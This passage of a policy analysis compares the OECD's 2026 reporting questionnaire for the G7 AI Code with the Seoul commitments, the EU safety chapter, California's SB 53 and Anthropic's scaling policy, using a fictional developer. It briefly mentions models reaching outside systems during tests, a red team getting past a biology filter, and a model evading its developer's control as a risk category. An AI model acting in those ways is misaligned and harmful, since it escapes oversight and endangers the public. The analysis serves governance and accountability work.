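| Weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and autonomy | No mention | Examples in the same box |
| Decision to release | How the organisation tests whether a model is fit to leave development | Who decides, on what evidence, and with which safeguards in place (2A) |
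| Rewards for reporting flaws | Part of a question on three subjects | A question of its own (4) |
| Wide-ranging harm | "Systemic risks" | Risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" (6) |
| Publication of risk policies | A question of its own | One of eight boxes (15A) |
| Protection of model weights | A written answer | Boxes (11C), then a written answer about security in general (11E) |
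| AI agents | No question | A question of its own (14) and boxes elsewhere |

### Thresholds enter the questionnaire

Question 1 is still about how an organisation defines or classifies risks, but it now has five tick boxes. An organisation ticks the second to report that it has set levels of dangerous capability that require safeguards once reached. The examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The OECD had left all of these out of version 1.0, although weapons and cyberattacks come first in the Code's list of risks.

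This box covers capability thresholds and the safeguards tied to them, two parts of a frontier safety framework that the Code lacks. An organisation can instead tick any of four easier options: that it keeps an internal list of risk types, follows an outside standard, consults outsiders, or does something else. A model developer without thresholds therefore never has to tick "no", though a reader who knows what to look for can see that the second box is empty. A developer that ticks it reports that it has thresholds, but not what they are.

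The details belong in Question 1A, which every respondent must answer in writing. The OECD asks how the organisation defines "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The phrasing closely follows the Seoul commitments of 2024, with the Code's word "unreasonable" in place of "intolerable". A footnote cites those commitments and describes two kinds of threshold:

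- A capability-based threshold depends on what a model can do. Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, uses one when it tests whether its model doubles novices' success at planning a biological procedure.
- A harm-severity-based threshold depends on the damage that could follow, including how large it is, how far it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. The OECD refers here to general risk-management standards from the US standards institute NIST and from ISO.

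The second kind suits many more organisations, but it is easier to fill with generalities. A company could write that it treats any risk with a "critical" impact rating as unreasonable, without explaining what counts as critical. A capability threshold can be vague too, but it at least concerns something a developer can test before release.

The OECD still does not say how large a risk must be to count as "unreasonable", although participants in the 2024 pilot had asked it to explain the term. A note to Question 1 quotes the OECD's AI Recommendation on the conditions to consider, which include normal use and foreseeable misuse. An organisation could not fairly assess a chatbot without considering misuse, but it still decides for itself what level of risk is unreasonable.

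The main concession, which directly follows the question, lets an organisation that doesn't use formal thresholds describe "policies, decision criteria, or governance processes" for severe risks instead. The OECD also suggests optional topics, including how safeguards increase with a model's capability or its propensity (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do). Respondents can therefore leave out the link between threshold and safeguard, which is at the centre of companies' own policies.

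### A developer's answer and a deployer's

Larkfield could answer Question 1A with the threshold and stopping rule it already has.

A hospital has no use for a threshold about biological weapons, but it can set one for its own risks. Suppose that it buys a model to sort images of patients' skin. It could write:

> We use the model to decide which images a dermatologist examines first. The risk is unreasonable if the model misses cancers in patients with darker skin more than 1.2 times as often as in other patients. We check the ratio every month. If it exceeds 1.2, we switch the model off and our dermatologists examine the images in order of arrival.

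This answer has a condition and a consequence that an outsider could recognise, even though it doesn't mention weapons. The hospital is also better placed than the model's developer to set this threshold, because it sees the patients and can find out which cancers the model missed.

The hospital could also have written:

> We do not use formal thresholds. A committee of senior clinicians reviews severe AI risks every quarter and takes appropriate action.

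Both answers satisfy Question 1A. The second may be all that a small clinic can manage, and the OECD had good reason not to exclude such clinics. But Larkfield could submit the same two sentences with "clinicians" changed to "engineers". The OECD did not limit the alternative to small firms or deployers, so a company that trains the most capable models may use it too.

The OECD could have avoided this by using the roles it had just introduced. It could have required model developers to state a capability threshold or say plainly that they have none, while letting other respondents choose the form of their answer. It already directs the question about training data to model developers alone.

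### Who can approve a release

Question 2A may be more likely than 1A to get respondents to state a stopping rule. They must briefly describe how they decide to deploy a model or system: who has the authority, what evidence and criteria they need, who signs off, and which safeguards "must be in place to move into deployment". The OECD offers no alternative for organisations without such a process.

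In their 2025 answers to the corresponding question, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google described their tests but gave no pass mark. Describing only tests would leave most of question 2A unanswered. Larkfield would also have to name the person who can release the model after the red team has got past the filter, or explain that nobody can.

Bogen and colleagues had recommended asking who makes decisions in high-risk situations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that these "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". The OECD asks directly about decision authority. It is less demanding about thresholds and audits, since a threshold in 1A need not be a number, and independent testing is only one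 example of the evidence an organisation might mention in 2A.

Question 2A has two limits. First, it covers only deployment, while OpenAI and Microsoft reported in 2025 that they would also stop developing a model under some conditions. A dangerous model can do harm before release if someone steals it or staff misuse it. Second, the question is very long. The OECD asks in the same sentence for any caveats about risk metrics, which drew some of Microsoft's and OpenAI's most candid answers in 2025. Companies may skip the caveats now that they are one item among many.

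The OECD also split up some combined questions. Rewards for people who report flaws now have their own question, with boxes for options including cash payments, legal protection and research grants. Question 2 lists about 15 methods of finding risks, and respondents also indicate whether a national AI safety or security institute took part in their testing.

### What became vaguer

In version 1.0, the OECD asked how organisations work with others on risks, "in particular systemic risks". In version 2.0, it refers instead to risks with wide, possibly cascading, effects on society and the economy. This is clearer than the undefined "systemic", and it recalls the chain reactions at the end of the Code's list. But it is more likely to make readers think of unemployment or a banking failure than of an engineered pathogen. The OECD still uses the older term in a box under Question 15A, where it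 mentions "indicative thresholds associated with systemic risks" as something that public documents might include.

The OECD put thresholds in the same box as capabilities, behaviours, limitations and suitable uses. A company that publishes only a list of its chatbot's weaknesses can therefore tick the box, and a reader cannot tell from the tick whether the company has published any thresholds.

The OECD also dropped the separate 2025 question on whether an organisation communicates its risk-management policies, a practice expected under the Code. In the 2026 version, "Risk management policies" is a box in Question 15A, on what public documents contain. The new wording is stricter in one respect, because the box is only for publicly available documents and the OECD asks for links to them. But a company that publishes no policy leaves the box empty, which is much less conspicuous than answering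 "no".

In the same list, the OECD now asks for less detail about tests. Version 1.0 asked whether public documents included "details and results" of safety evaluations, while version 2.0 asks about a "summary of results". For Larkfield, the details would include how many novices succeeded with the model and how many without it, but it could summarize the results by saying in one sentence that the model performed acceptably.

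The OECD also dropped the words "bias", "discrimination" and "disinformation" in version 2.0. The nearest equivalents are "fairness", "differential outcomes across user groups" and "information integrity". The OECD gave no reason for the change in its launch announcement. The hospital's problem with darker skin would still fit under the new terms, but they are milder and more often describe a good to pursue than a harm to prevent. Version 1.0 named the societal risks on the Code's list but not the weapons risks, and version 2.0 nearly reverses this.

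Respondents now report how they protect model weights mainly by ticking boxes for measures such as secure storage and role-based access. One option is that the organisation has delegated this protection by contract to a model or infrastructure provider, which makes sense for deployers. The OECD still does not ask whether protection increases when a model becomes more dangerous.

### AI agents and the New Delhi commitments

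An AI agent is a system that can act with some independence, using tools to pursue a goal. Version 1.0 did not mention agents. In Question 14 of version 2.0, the OECD asks whether an organisation develops or deploys them and, if so, which controls it applies:

1. limits on what the agent can do, such as a list of permitted tools;
2. human oversight, for example approval before a sensitive action;
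3. monitoring for unusual behaviour, including between several agents;
4. logs of what the agent did.

Question 14 also has a box for "Not currently implemented", which gives an organisation that runs agents without controls an obvious way to admit it. This makes a gap easier to report than it is in Question 1. A company might be reluctant to tick the box, but it can truthfully avoid doing so only if it has at least one control.

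Other questions also cover agents. Respondents can report that they assess the risks of several agents interacting, that they tell users when a system is acting on their behalf, and that they have emergency controls, such as interrupting a series of actions or withdrawing an agent's authority. These controls can stop a system that is already running, which a frontier safety framework's rule about release does not do.

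These items restore parts of the Code that version 1.0 had left out. In 2023 the G7 listed tool use, interaction between systems and control of physical equipment among the risks to health and safety. The agent questions are especially useful to deployers, because a bank that lets an agent make payments decides how much money the agent may move. But the OECD does not ask the bank to state that limit or the size of loss that would lead it to switch the agent off.

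Two other additions come from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary promises for AI companies from India's AI summit in February 2026. Question 2 now has a box for tests in several languages and cultural contexts, done with local partners. These tests can matter for severe risks too, since a filter that works in English may fail in Hindi. Question 20, also new, covers whether an organisation publishes anonymised statistics about how people use its AI, by occupation, sector or country. It has little to do with preventing harm, and the OECD describes its purpose as understanding AI adoption and its economic effects.

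In the 2024 pilot, six organisations asked the OECD to align the form with other voluntary schemes, and the 2026 version draws on both the Seoul and New Delhi commitments. The OECD took a rule about danger from the Seoul commitments and made it flexible. It also took activities from the New Delhi commitments, and respondents can answer questions about these with a tick, a "yes" or a "no".

### Who filed in the second round

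By 30 November, the OECD had published 35 reports from 2026, compared with 25 for the whole of 2025. It dates 31 of the 2026 reports to 2 October and the other four to November. French organisations filed ten, the most of any country, after filing none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, which probably explains much of the increase. Japanese organisations filed eight, American ones seven and Canadian ones four. Italian and British organisations had still filed none.

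More than half of the organisations were new, including the Canadian model developer Cohere, the Paris transport operator RATP, the advertising technology firm Criteo and the legal research company Jus Mundi. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again. Google probably did too, since one American entry has no name in the list's text and Google's 2025 entry has the same gap.

The list shows who filed but not what they wrote about thresholds. In 2025, METR found capability thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI but not in Cohere's. The alternative in Question 1A is therefore more relevant to Cohere than to the other three, unless Cohere has since adopted thresholds.

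In 2025 Anthropic answered the question about classifying risk with a link to its Transparency Hub, and Question 1A in version 2.0 of the questionnaire does not rule out doing so again. The hub is now easier to connect to the Code because Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* labels individual practices with the promises they relate to. It lists the Code beside an anonymous channel where staff can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version of the questionnaire mentions confidential channels of this kind in its question about staff training.

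OpenAI has two documents it could cite in its answer. On the day the OECD launched version 2.0, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices meet new rules in California and the European Union. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. An answer that cites only the newer document could therefore omit internal practices that OpenAI says go beyond the law.

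Most of the organisations that pledged in May had not filed by the end of November. The OECD named 55 in its launch announcement, and only 20 of them are on the November list. The missing 35 include:

- Amazon, SoftBank, Preferred Networks, ABEJA and KYP.ai, which all filed in 2025;
- Mistral AI, which sat on the task force for version 1.0 but has not filed in either year;
- larger French companies such as Capgemini and Sopra Steria;
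- the fashion retailer Zalando.

The organisations may still keep these pledges, because they did not promise a date and the OECD accepts reports at any time. Amazon's first report came half a year after the original target. But the pledge was a poor guide to who would take part. Anthropic filed without appearing on the May list, and Meta and xAI, which both had capability thresholds in METR's comparison, neither pledged nor filed.

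In May the OECD asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis to submit reports by 1 September. It later announced a fuller analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027. In November, therefore, the OECD had yet to publish that fuller analysis, including its account of how organisations answered the threshold questions.

### Why the OECD widened the audience

The OECD had several reasons to go beyond large developers. First, it wanted to reach smaller firms with a simpler form. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, argued in 2025 that voluntary reporting gives companies "common reference points", which can spread good practice and encourage smaller firms to adopt AI (republished by EACCNY, a business association). Even if no one ever reads its report, a start-up might realise from Question 14 that it has no logs of what its agent does.

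Another argument is that developers do not control how people use their models. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital and a retailer that use the same image model. The hospital could harm patients if the model is less accurate for darker skin. The retailer, which uses the model to process returned goods, could lose money to fraudsters who learn to fool it. Each company controls how it uses the model but not how the developer trained it. A questionnaire for developers alone would miss both dangers, and no developer could set a sensible threshold for every use of its model.

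The third argument is that common reporting leads organisations towards common practice. In a post on its AI website, the OECD compares the framework with the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose standards became reference points over time. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a company can file a vague report, or none, and carry on as before, while one that ignores internet standards cannot connect its equipment to anyone else's.

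Climate reporting is probably a closer parallel. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first reported their emissions in inconsistent formats. A task force issued common recommendations in 2017, which later became part of mandatory standards. After the United Kingdom made such reporting compulsory for listed companies, those companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent relative to similar European firms. On this account, a voluntary form can be worth having even if the early reports are weak, because it gives regulators something to standardise. But emissions fell after reporting became compulsory, so the example supports the OECD's questionnaire mainly as a step towards compulsory reporting.

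These arguments justify asking deployers about risk, but they do not show that deployers and model developers should get the same question about thresholds. *Unmitigated?* draws on a survey of 272 AI risk experts, who assigned the most responsibility for addressing risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governance actors such as regulators. If they are right, the OECD should expect more from Larkfield than from the hospital, but it does not do so in Question 1A.

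### Can a company report without matching safeguards to risks?

Saeri and colleagues call the OECD framework an "initial attempt" to standardise what companies disclose, and describe it as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. They want companies to state which AI risks they face and which mitigations address each risk, so that outsiders can judge whether the most important risks are under control.

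Version 2.0 does not require respondents to say which measure addresses which risk. A respondent ticks its methods for finding risks in Question 2, its measures for secure testing in Question 8 and its cybersecurity controls in Question 11. Question 7 has a table for risk-management practices, but its rows are stages of the AI lifecycle, such as design, data collection and deployment. Larkfield could complete all of these questions, and a reader would still not know which measure is supposed to stop a novice from getting help with a pathogen. The hospital could report encryption, staff training and an ethics committee, none of which would reveal a missed cancer.

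An organisation can make the connection in its answers to 1A and 2A. The prompt on how safeguards increase with capability invites this, and the one on safeguards required before deployment comes close to requiring it. But neither question requires the organisation to list its risks first, so Larkfield could name a filter as a condition of release without saying what the filter blocks. A table with a row for each severe risk and columns for the threshold, the safeguard and the person who can stop the release would close most of this gap, and it might be quicker to fill in than the existing boxes.

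Some evidence suggests that companies will not volunteer the missing information. Saeri and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. A language model classified the passages, and people checked every classification. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company acknowledged "dangerous capabilities", which covers systems acquiring abilities such as deception or spreading copies of themselves.

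The pattern was similar among general-purpose AI developers in the sample, of whom 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Across all 24 risks, companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely to acknowledge it than other companies were.

The study is limited as evidence about the OECD's form because the researchers analysed annual reports and similar documents, not answers to the questionnaire, and the sample omits several leading AI developers that are not listed on a stock exchange. The researchers also acknowledge that a company that doesn't mention a risk in its annual report isn't necessarily ignoring it. Still, the results suggest that a questionnaire gets little information about severe risks unless it names them. If so, the new box in Question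 1 is an improvement on version 1.0, in which developers had to bring up dangerous capabilities unprompted.

Saeri and colleagues propose that every company report on a standard set of risks, plus others chosen to fit its sector and its role in the AI supply chain. They do not argue for going back to a form for developers only. The hospital would then have to address unequal performance, and Larkfield would have to address biological weapons. In version 2.0, the OECD uses an organisation's role to suggest which questions it should answer, but lets the organisation decide which risks to cover.

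## How do these texts compare with rules written only for frontier developers?

Three later texts that apply only to frontier developers cover thresholds, which the G7 left out of the Code. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to set thresholds and to stop if they could not keep a model's risks below them. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 has a similar rule, and the European Commission can check whether signatories follow it. California's SB 53, enacted that September, requires large developers to publish and follow a policy that covers thresholds, but does not require a stopping rule. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so the Code looks weaker beside company policies from 2023 than beside some of today's.

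| Text | Who is covered | What organisations publish | Thresholds | Must development or release ever stop? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code (2023) | Developers of the most advanced AI | Reports on models and risk policies, as a recommendation | None | Only under the undefined phrase "not acceptable" | Nobody |
| OECD questionnaires (2025 and 2026) | Any willing organisation in an eligible country | Their answers | No question in version 1.0; a question with an alternative in version 2.0 | No | Nobody |
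| Seoul commitments (2024) | Companies that signed | A safety framework | Each company sets its own in advance | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Nobody |
| EU safety and security chapter (2025) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | Each company defines and justifies risk tiers | Yes, until the company finds the risks acceptable | The European Commission |
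| SB 53 (2025) | Mainly developers with very large models and revenues | A framework, and a report on each new model | Each company describes its own | Only if the company's framework says so | California's Attorney General |

### The Seoul commitments

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments and lists the first sixteen signatories. They include most of the large American developers and companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. One signatory, Zhipu.ai, cannot take part in the OECD's questionnaire because organisations based in China are not eligible. None of the sixteen is Japanese, although Japanese organisations filed more reports in the questionnaire's first round than those from any other country.

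Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company would:

1. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and give examples;
2. assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and how close it is to doing so;
3. explain which safeguards will keep the risk within the thresholds;
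4. describe what it will do if a model reaches one, and carry on only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

If no safeguard can achieve this, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. The UK government highlighted this promise when it announced the commitments.

The Seoul text and the Code both build on the White House commitments of July 2023, which the Seoul signatories reaffirm in their original order. The Seoul text adds thresholds and a rule about stopping, which shows that a voluntary international text could include them just seven months after the Code.

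The promise is only as strict as the thresholds each company chooses. A company can base them on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Signatories may also change their approach if they explain why in public. No one is responsible for objecting if they break the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) counted twelve published frameworks. On that count, at least four of the original sixteen signatories had published no framework ten months after the deadline.

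### The EU's safety and security chapter

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers can show compliance by signing the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties.

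Signatories first write what amounts to a frontier safety framework. They define and justify tiers of risk, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. Such a forecast could give a regulator some warning, but neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 requires one.

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories make go/no-go decisions about development, release and use based on whether the risks are acceptable. The rule therefore applies to models still in development, whereas the OECD's 2026 question about who may approve a release covers only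 deployment.

The company still decides what counts as acceptable, as it does under the Code, but here it has to write down its criteria beforehand and defend them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Signatories give the office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. Once a model is on the market, they also review the framework at least every twelve months, and the review has to cover any times they did not follow it.

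The public gets much less, because signatories need only publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. By contrast, anyone can read the OECD's reports in full, but nobody has the power to demand a better answer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the EU chapter's standard "goes far beyond current industry practices".

### California's SB 53

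The main duties in SB 53 apply to "large frontier developers". The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties.

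A large developer has to publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards based on its tests, uses outside assessors and protects its model weights. The law covers far fewer dangers than the Code. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few ways. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control.

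With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. This resembles the transparency report in Action 3 of the Code, but the legislature wrote "shall" where the G7 wrote "should". The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

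The legislature did not say where a threshold should lie or what must happen when a model crosses it. A developer must review whether its safeguards are adequate when deciding whether to deploy a model, but the law does not forbid deployment if the developer finds them inadequate. The law penalises a company that breaks its own framework, so a stopping rule becomes enforceable once a company has written one into its framework. This also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. To limit this problem, the law requires developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

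New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Enforcement in late 2026

Only the EU and California can penalize a frontier developer under these texts. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, describes a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

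SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the framework or reporting duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue cut-off and far less for the largest developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit would probably hurt more than the fine.

Both systems are too new to have much of a record. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear in California what it means for a company to violate its own framework, and it may take a court case to settle this. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first annual summary of safety incidents until 2027.

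### A model that helps novices towards a biological weapon

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, tests a new model and finds that it gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. The red team can still get past the filter. Larkfield has signed the Seoul and EU texts, is large enough for SB 53, and had planned to release the model next month. Each text requires something different of it:

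- The Code recommends that Larkfield reduce the danger until the model poses no "unreasonable" risk, and publish details of its evaluations if it releases the model. It also calls deployments that create substantial risks "not acceptable". Larkfield decides whether the remaining risk is unreasonable or substantial.
- Under version 1.0 of the questionnaire, Larkfield has nothing to do about this model. If it files a report, it can describe its testing in general and leave out both biology and the result.
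- Under version 2.0, Larkfield has to describe its threshold for severe risks or some other process, and the safeguards that must be in place before a release. It does not have to report that this model has crossed the threshold.
- Under the Seoul commitments, it compares the result with the threshold it set in advance. If the model has crossed it, Larkfield strengthens the filter and goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If nothing works, it abandons the model.
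- Under the EU chapter, it has to assess this danger, because biological weapons are on the chapter's list of specified risks. It works out which tier the model has reached, adds the safeguards for that tier and repeats the assessment. It holds the model back until it finds the risk acceptable, and reports the process to the AI Office.
- Under SB 53, it follows its own framework and publishes a summary of the test results no later than the release. If it is already using the model internally, it includes the risk in its summaries to the state.

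SB 53 stops Larkfield's release because the company's published policy forbids releasing the model while the filter fails. A rival whose framework has no such rule could release an equally dangerous model in California. The rival would have to disclose the assessment and apply whatever safeguards its framework describes, but the statute would not require it to delay the release.

SB 53 does not count a risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form elsewhere. Larkfield could hardly argue that the model only repeats what is online, because novices who used it in Larkfield's test did far better than the comparison group, who used a search engine.

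Version 2.0 might still influence this case before the tests begin, because a company that has named its threshold and its decision-maker in a public report would find it harder to improvise once it has the results. But only the Seoul, EU and Californian texts require Larkfield to do something about this particular model.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published a month before the Code, had all five parts of a frontier safety framework, and the company has revised it repeatedly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation but does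 not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard has to withstand.

The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. Stronger security against theft by states, for example, moved to the recommendations.

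Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others carry on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Under the new policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also commits to delaying if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet done the same.

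Both situations concern only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or dramatically speed up AI research. A worrying result in a biology test would not trigger either one. For models that significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, Anthropic promises in version 3.4 protections at least as strong as those already in place, including filters, access controls and red-teaming. Version 3.4 does not require Anthropic to stop the release if the filters fail, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even in cases its commitments do not cover.

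This leaves version 3.0 in some tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic can reply that the commitments also let signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, and that it published its own.

Williams and Freund, who analysed the change for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were rather negative about it at first but became more positive. They point out that the old pledge was never unconditional, because a footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also doubted that the company would have paused. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain a promise the company would not follow,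 and Anthropic did not lower any existing protections.

They worry mainly that dropping the pledge makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the pledge would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. Reporting a high risk and defending the release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

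In return, Anthropic added a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers certain internal models as well as public ones and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer has to examine the report only if it covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review.

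### How good are the company frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science.

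The scores are low partly because of the choice of comparison, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. The researchers concede that scoring involves judgement and that a written commitment may not match what a company does. They also scored the frameworks before Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, so its 34% score applies to the older version.

Their specific findings are more useful than the totals for judging the Code. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Some frameworks had also weakened over time without a clear justification.

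Much of this also applies to the Code. The companies' policies share two of its main weaknesses, the qualifier "as appropriate" and an undefined "unreasonable" risk. The Code also lacks a stated level of danger that calls for a response, which even a mediocre framework usually has.

The change in company practice matters more for version 2.0 of the questionnaire. Its threshold question looks weak compared with Anthropic's 2023 policy because it does not require a developer to stop. The difference is smaller with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, under which a dangerous result in a biology test also leads to safeguards and a decision by the company, with no fixed point at which it must hold the model back. But OpenAI and Microsoft both described firmer stopping rules in the reports they filed in 2025, so Anthropic's current policy is a poor guide to what the whole industry would accept. Anthropic's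 Risk Reports also require much more evidence about particular models than the OECD does.

### Could the G7 have left thresholds to other texts?

A defender of the Code could argue that the G7 should write broad guidance for many developers, while more specialised texts set thresholds for the few companies that need them. Something like this arrangement exists today, and it is reasonable. California's $500 million cut-off would make little sense in a document meant for universities as well as companies.

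When the G7 issued its Code in 2023, it may have hoped that other rules would fill the gaps, but it had none to rely on. The Seoul commitments came almost seven months later, the EU chapter more than twenty months later, and SB 53 almost two years later. The EU's AI Act was still under negotiation. The British paper on company safety policies did describe thresholds, but it was published only three days before the Code, and in it the UK Government warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

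The argument is stronger for the OECD. When version 1.0 opened on 7 February 2025, the Seoul signatories were due to publish their frameworks within days, so the OECD could expect the largest developers to disclose their thresholds elsewhere. Even then, the OECD could have connected its reports to those frameworks with one question asking for a link. By the time of version 2.0, all three texts existed, and the OECD used the Seoul wording for its new question.

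The specialised texts also don't cover every developer. A Japanese developer may not have signed the Seoul commitments, may offer no model with systemic risk in the EU, and may train its models with too little computing power for California's law to apply. None of the three would then oblige it to set a threshold, and the OECD's questionnaire might be the only one of these texts with a question about whether it has one.

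## Does filing a report hold a developer to anything?

Filing a report commits a developer to very little that anyone can enforce. Under the rules for version 1.0, the OECD could remove an organisation from its public listing for acting inconsistently with its report, but nobody had the job of checking. A report may still influence a company indirectly, and the best evidence for this concerns coordination between the company's departments. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. Even in these cases, it is hard to show that either company had contradicted its earlier report.

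### What the OECD checked

Under the OECD's rules for version 1.0, staff checked eligibility, completeness and links but not substance, and each organisation attested that its answers were true to the best of its knowledge.

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, had reported that its filter against biological weapons requests withstood every attack, when the red team had got past it in an afternoon. OECD staff would have caught any broken web links in that answer, but they would not have caught the false claim.

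The OECD reserved two stronger powers. It could ask for supporting information that it would not publish, and request extra submissions between annual reports. It could have used the first to ask Larkfield for the red team's results. But the rules did not specify what would prompt such a request, and the OECD never had to make one.

The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* describes the questionnaire as a "monitoring mechanism" for the Code. This is accurate only in a limited sense, because the OECD monitors what organisations write about themselves.

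### The four grounds for delisting

The OECD could remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand, its public list of participants, if the organisation:

1. turned out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
2. had not completed the questionnaire for over a year;
3. did not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission;
4. acted in a way "not in line with its submission", or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

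The fourth ground for delisting comes closest to making a report binding. If Larkfield wrote that it would not release a model until the filter worked, and then released one with a broken filter, the OECD would have a reason to delist it. If Larkfield had written only that it manages risks in line with its risk appetite, the same release would not contradict its report. The rule therefore puts the most pressure on companies that make specific promises, which gives a cautious company a reason to stay vague.

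The rules also don't specify who would investigate or whether an outsider could complain. Because OECD staff did not check the substance of reports, a case would probably have to start with a journalist, a regulator or an employee of the company. The penalty is also mild. Losing the listing might matter to a small advisory firm that uses it to win clients, but a company the size of OpenAI would suffer little beyond some bad publicity.

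### Which rules survive in version 2.0

| Subject | Rules for version 1.0 | Launch announcement and disclaimer for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The organisation attests that its information is true to the best of its knowledge | The organisation is solely responsible for accuracy |
| Renewal | At least every 12 months | Organisations are "invited" to update annually |
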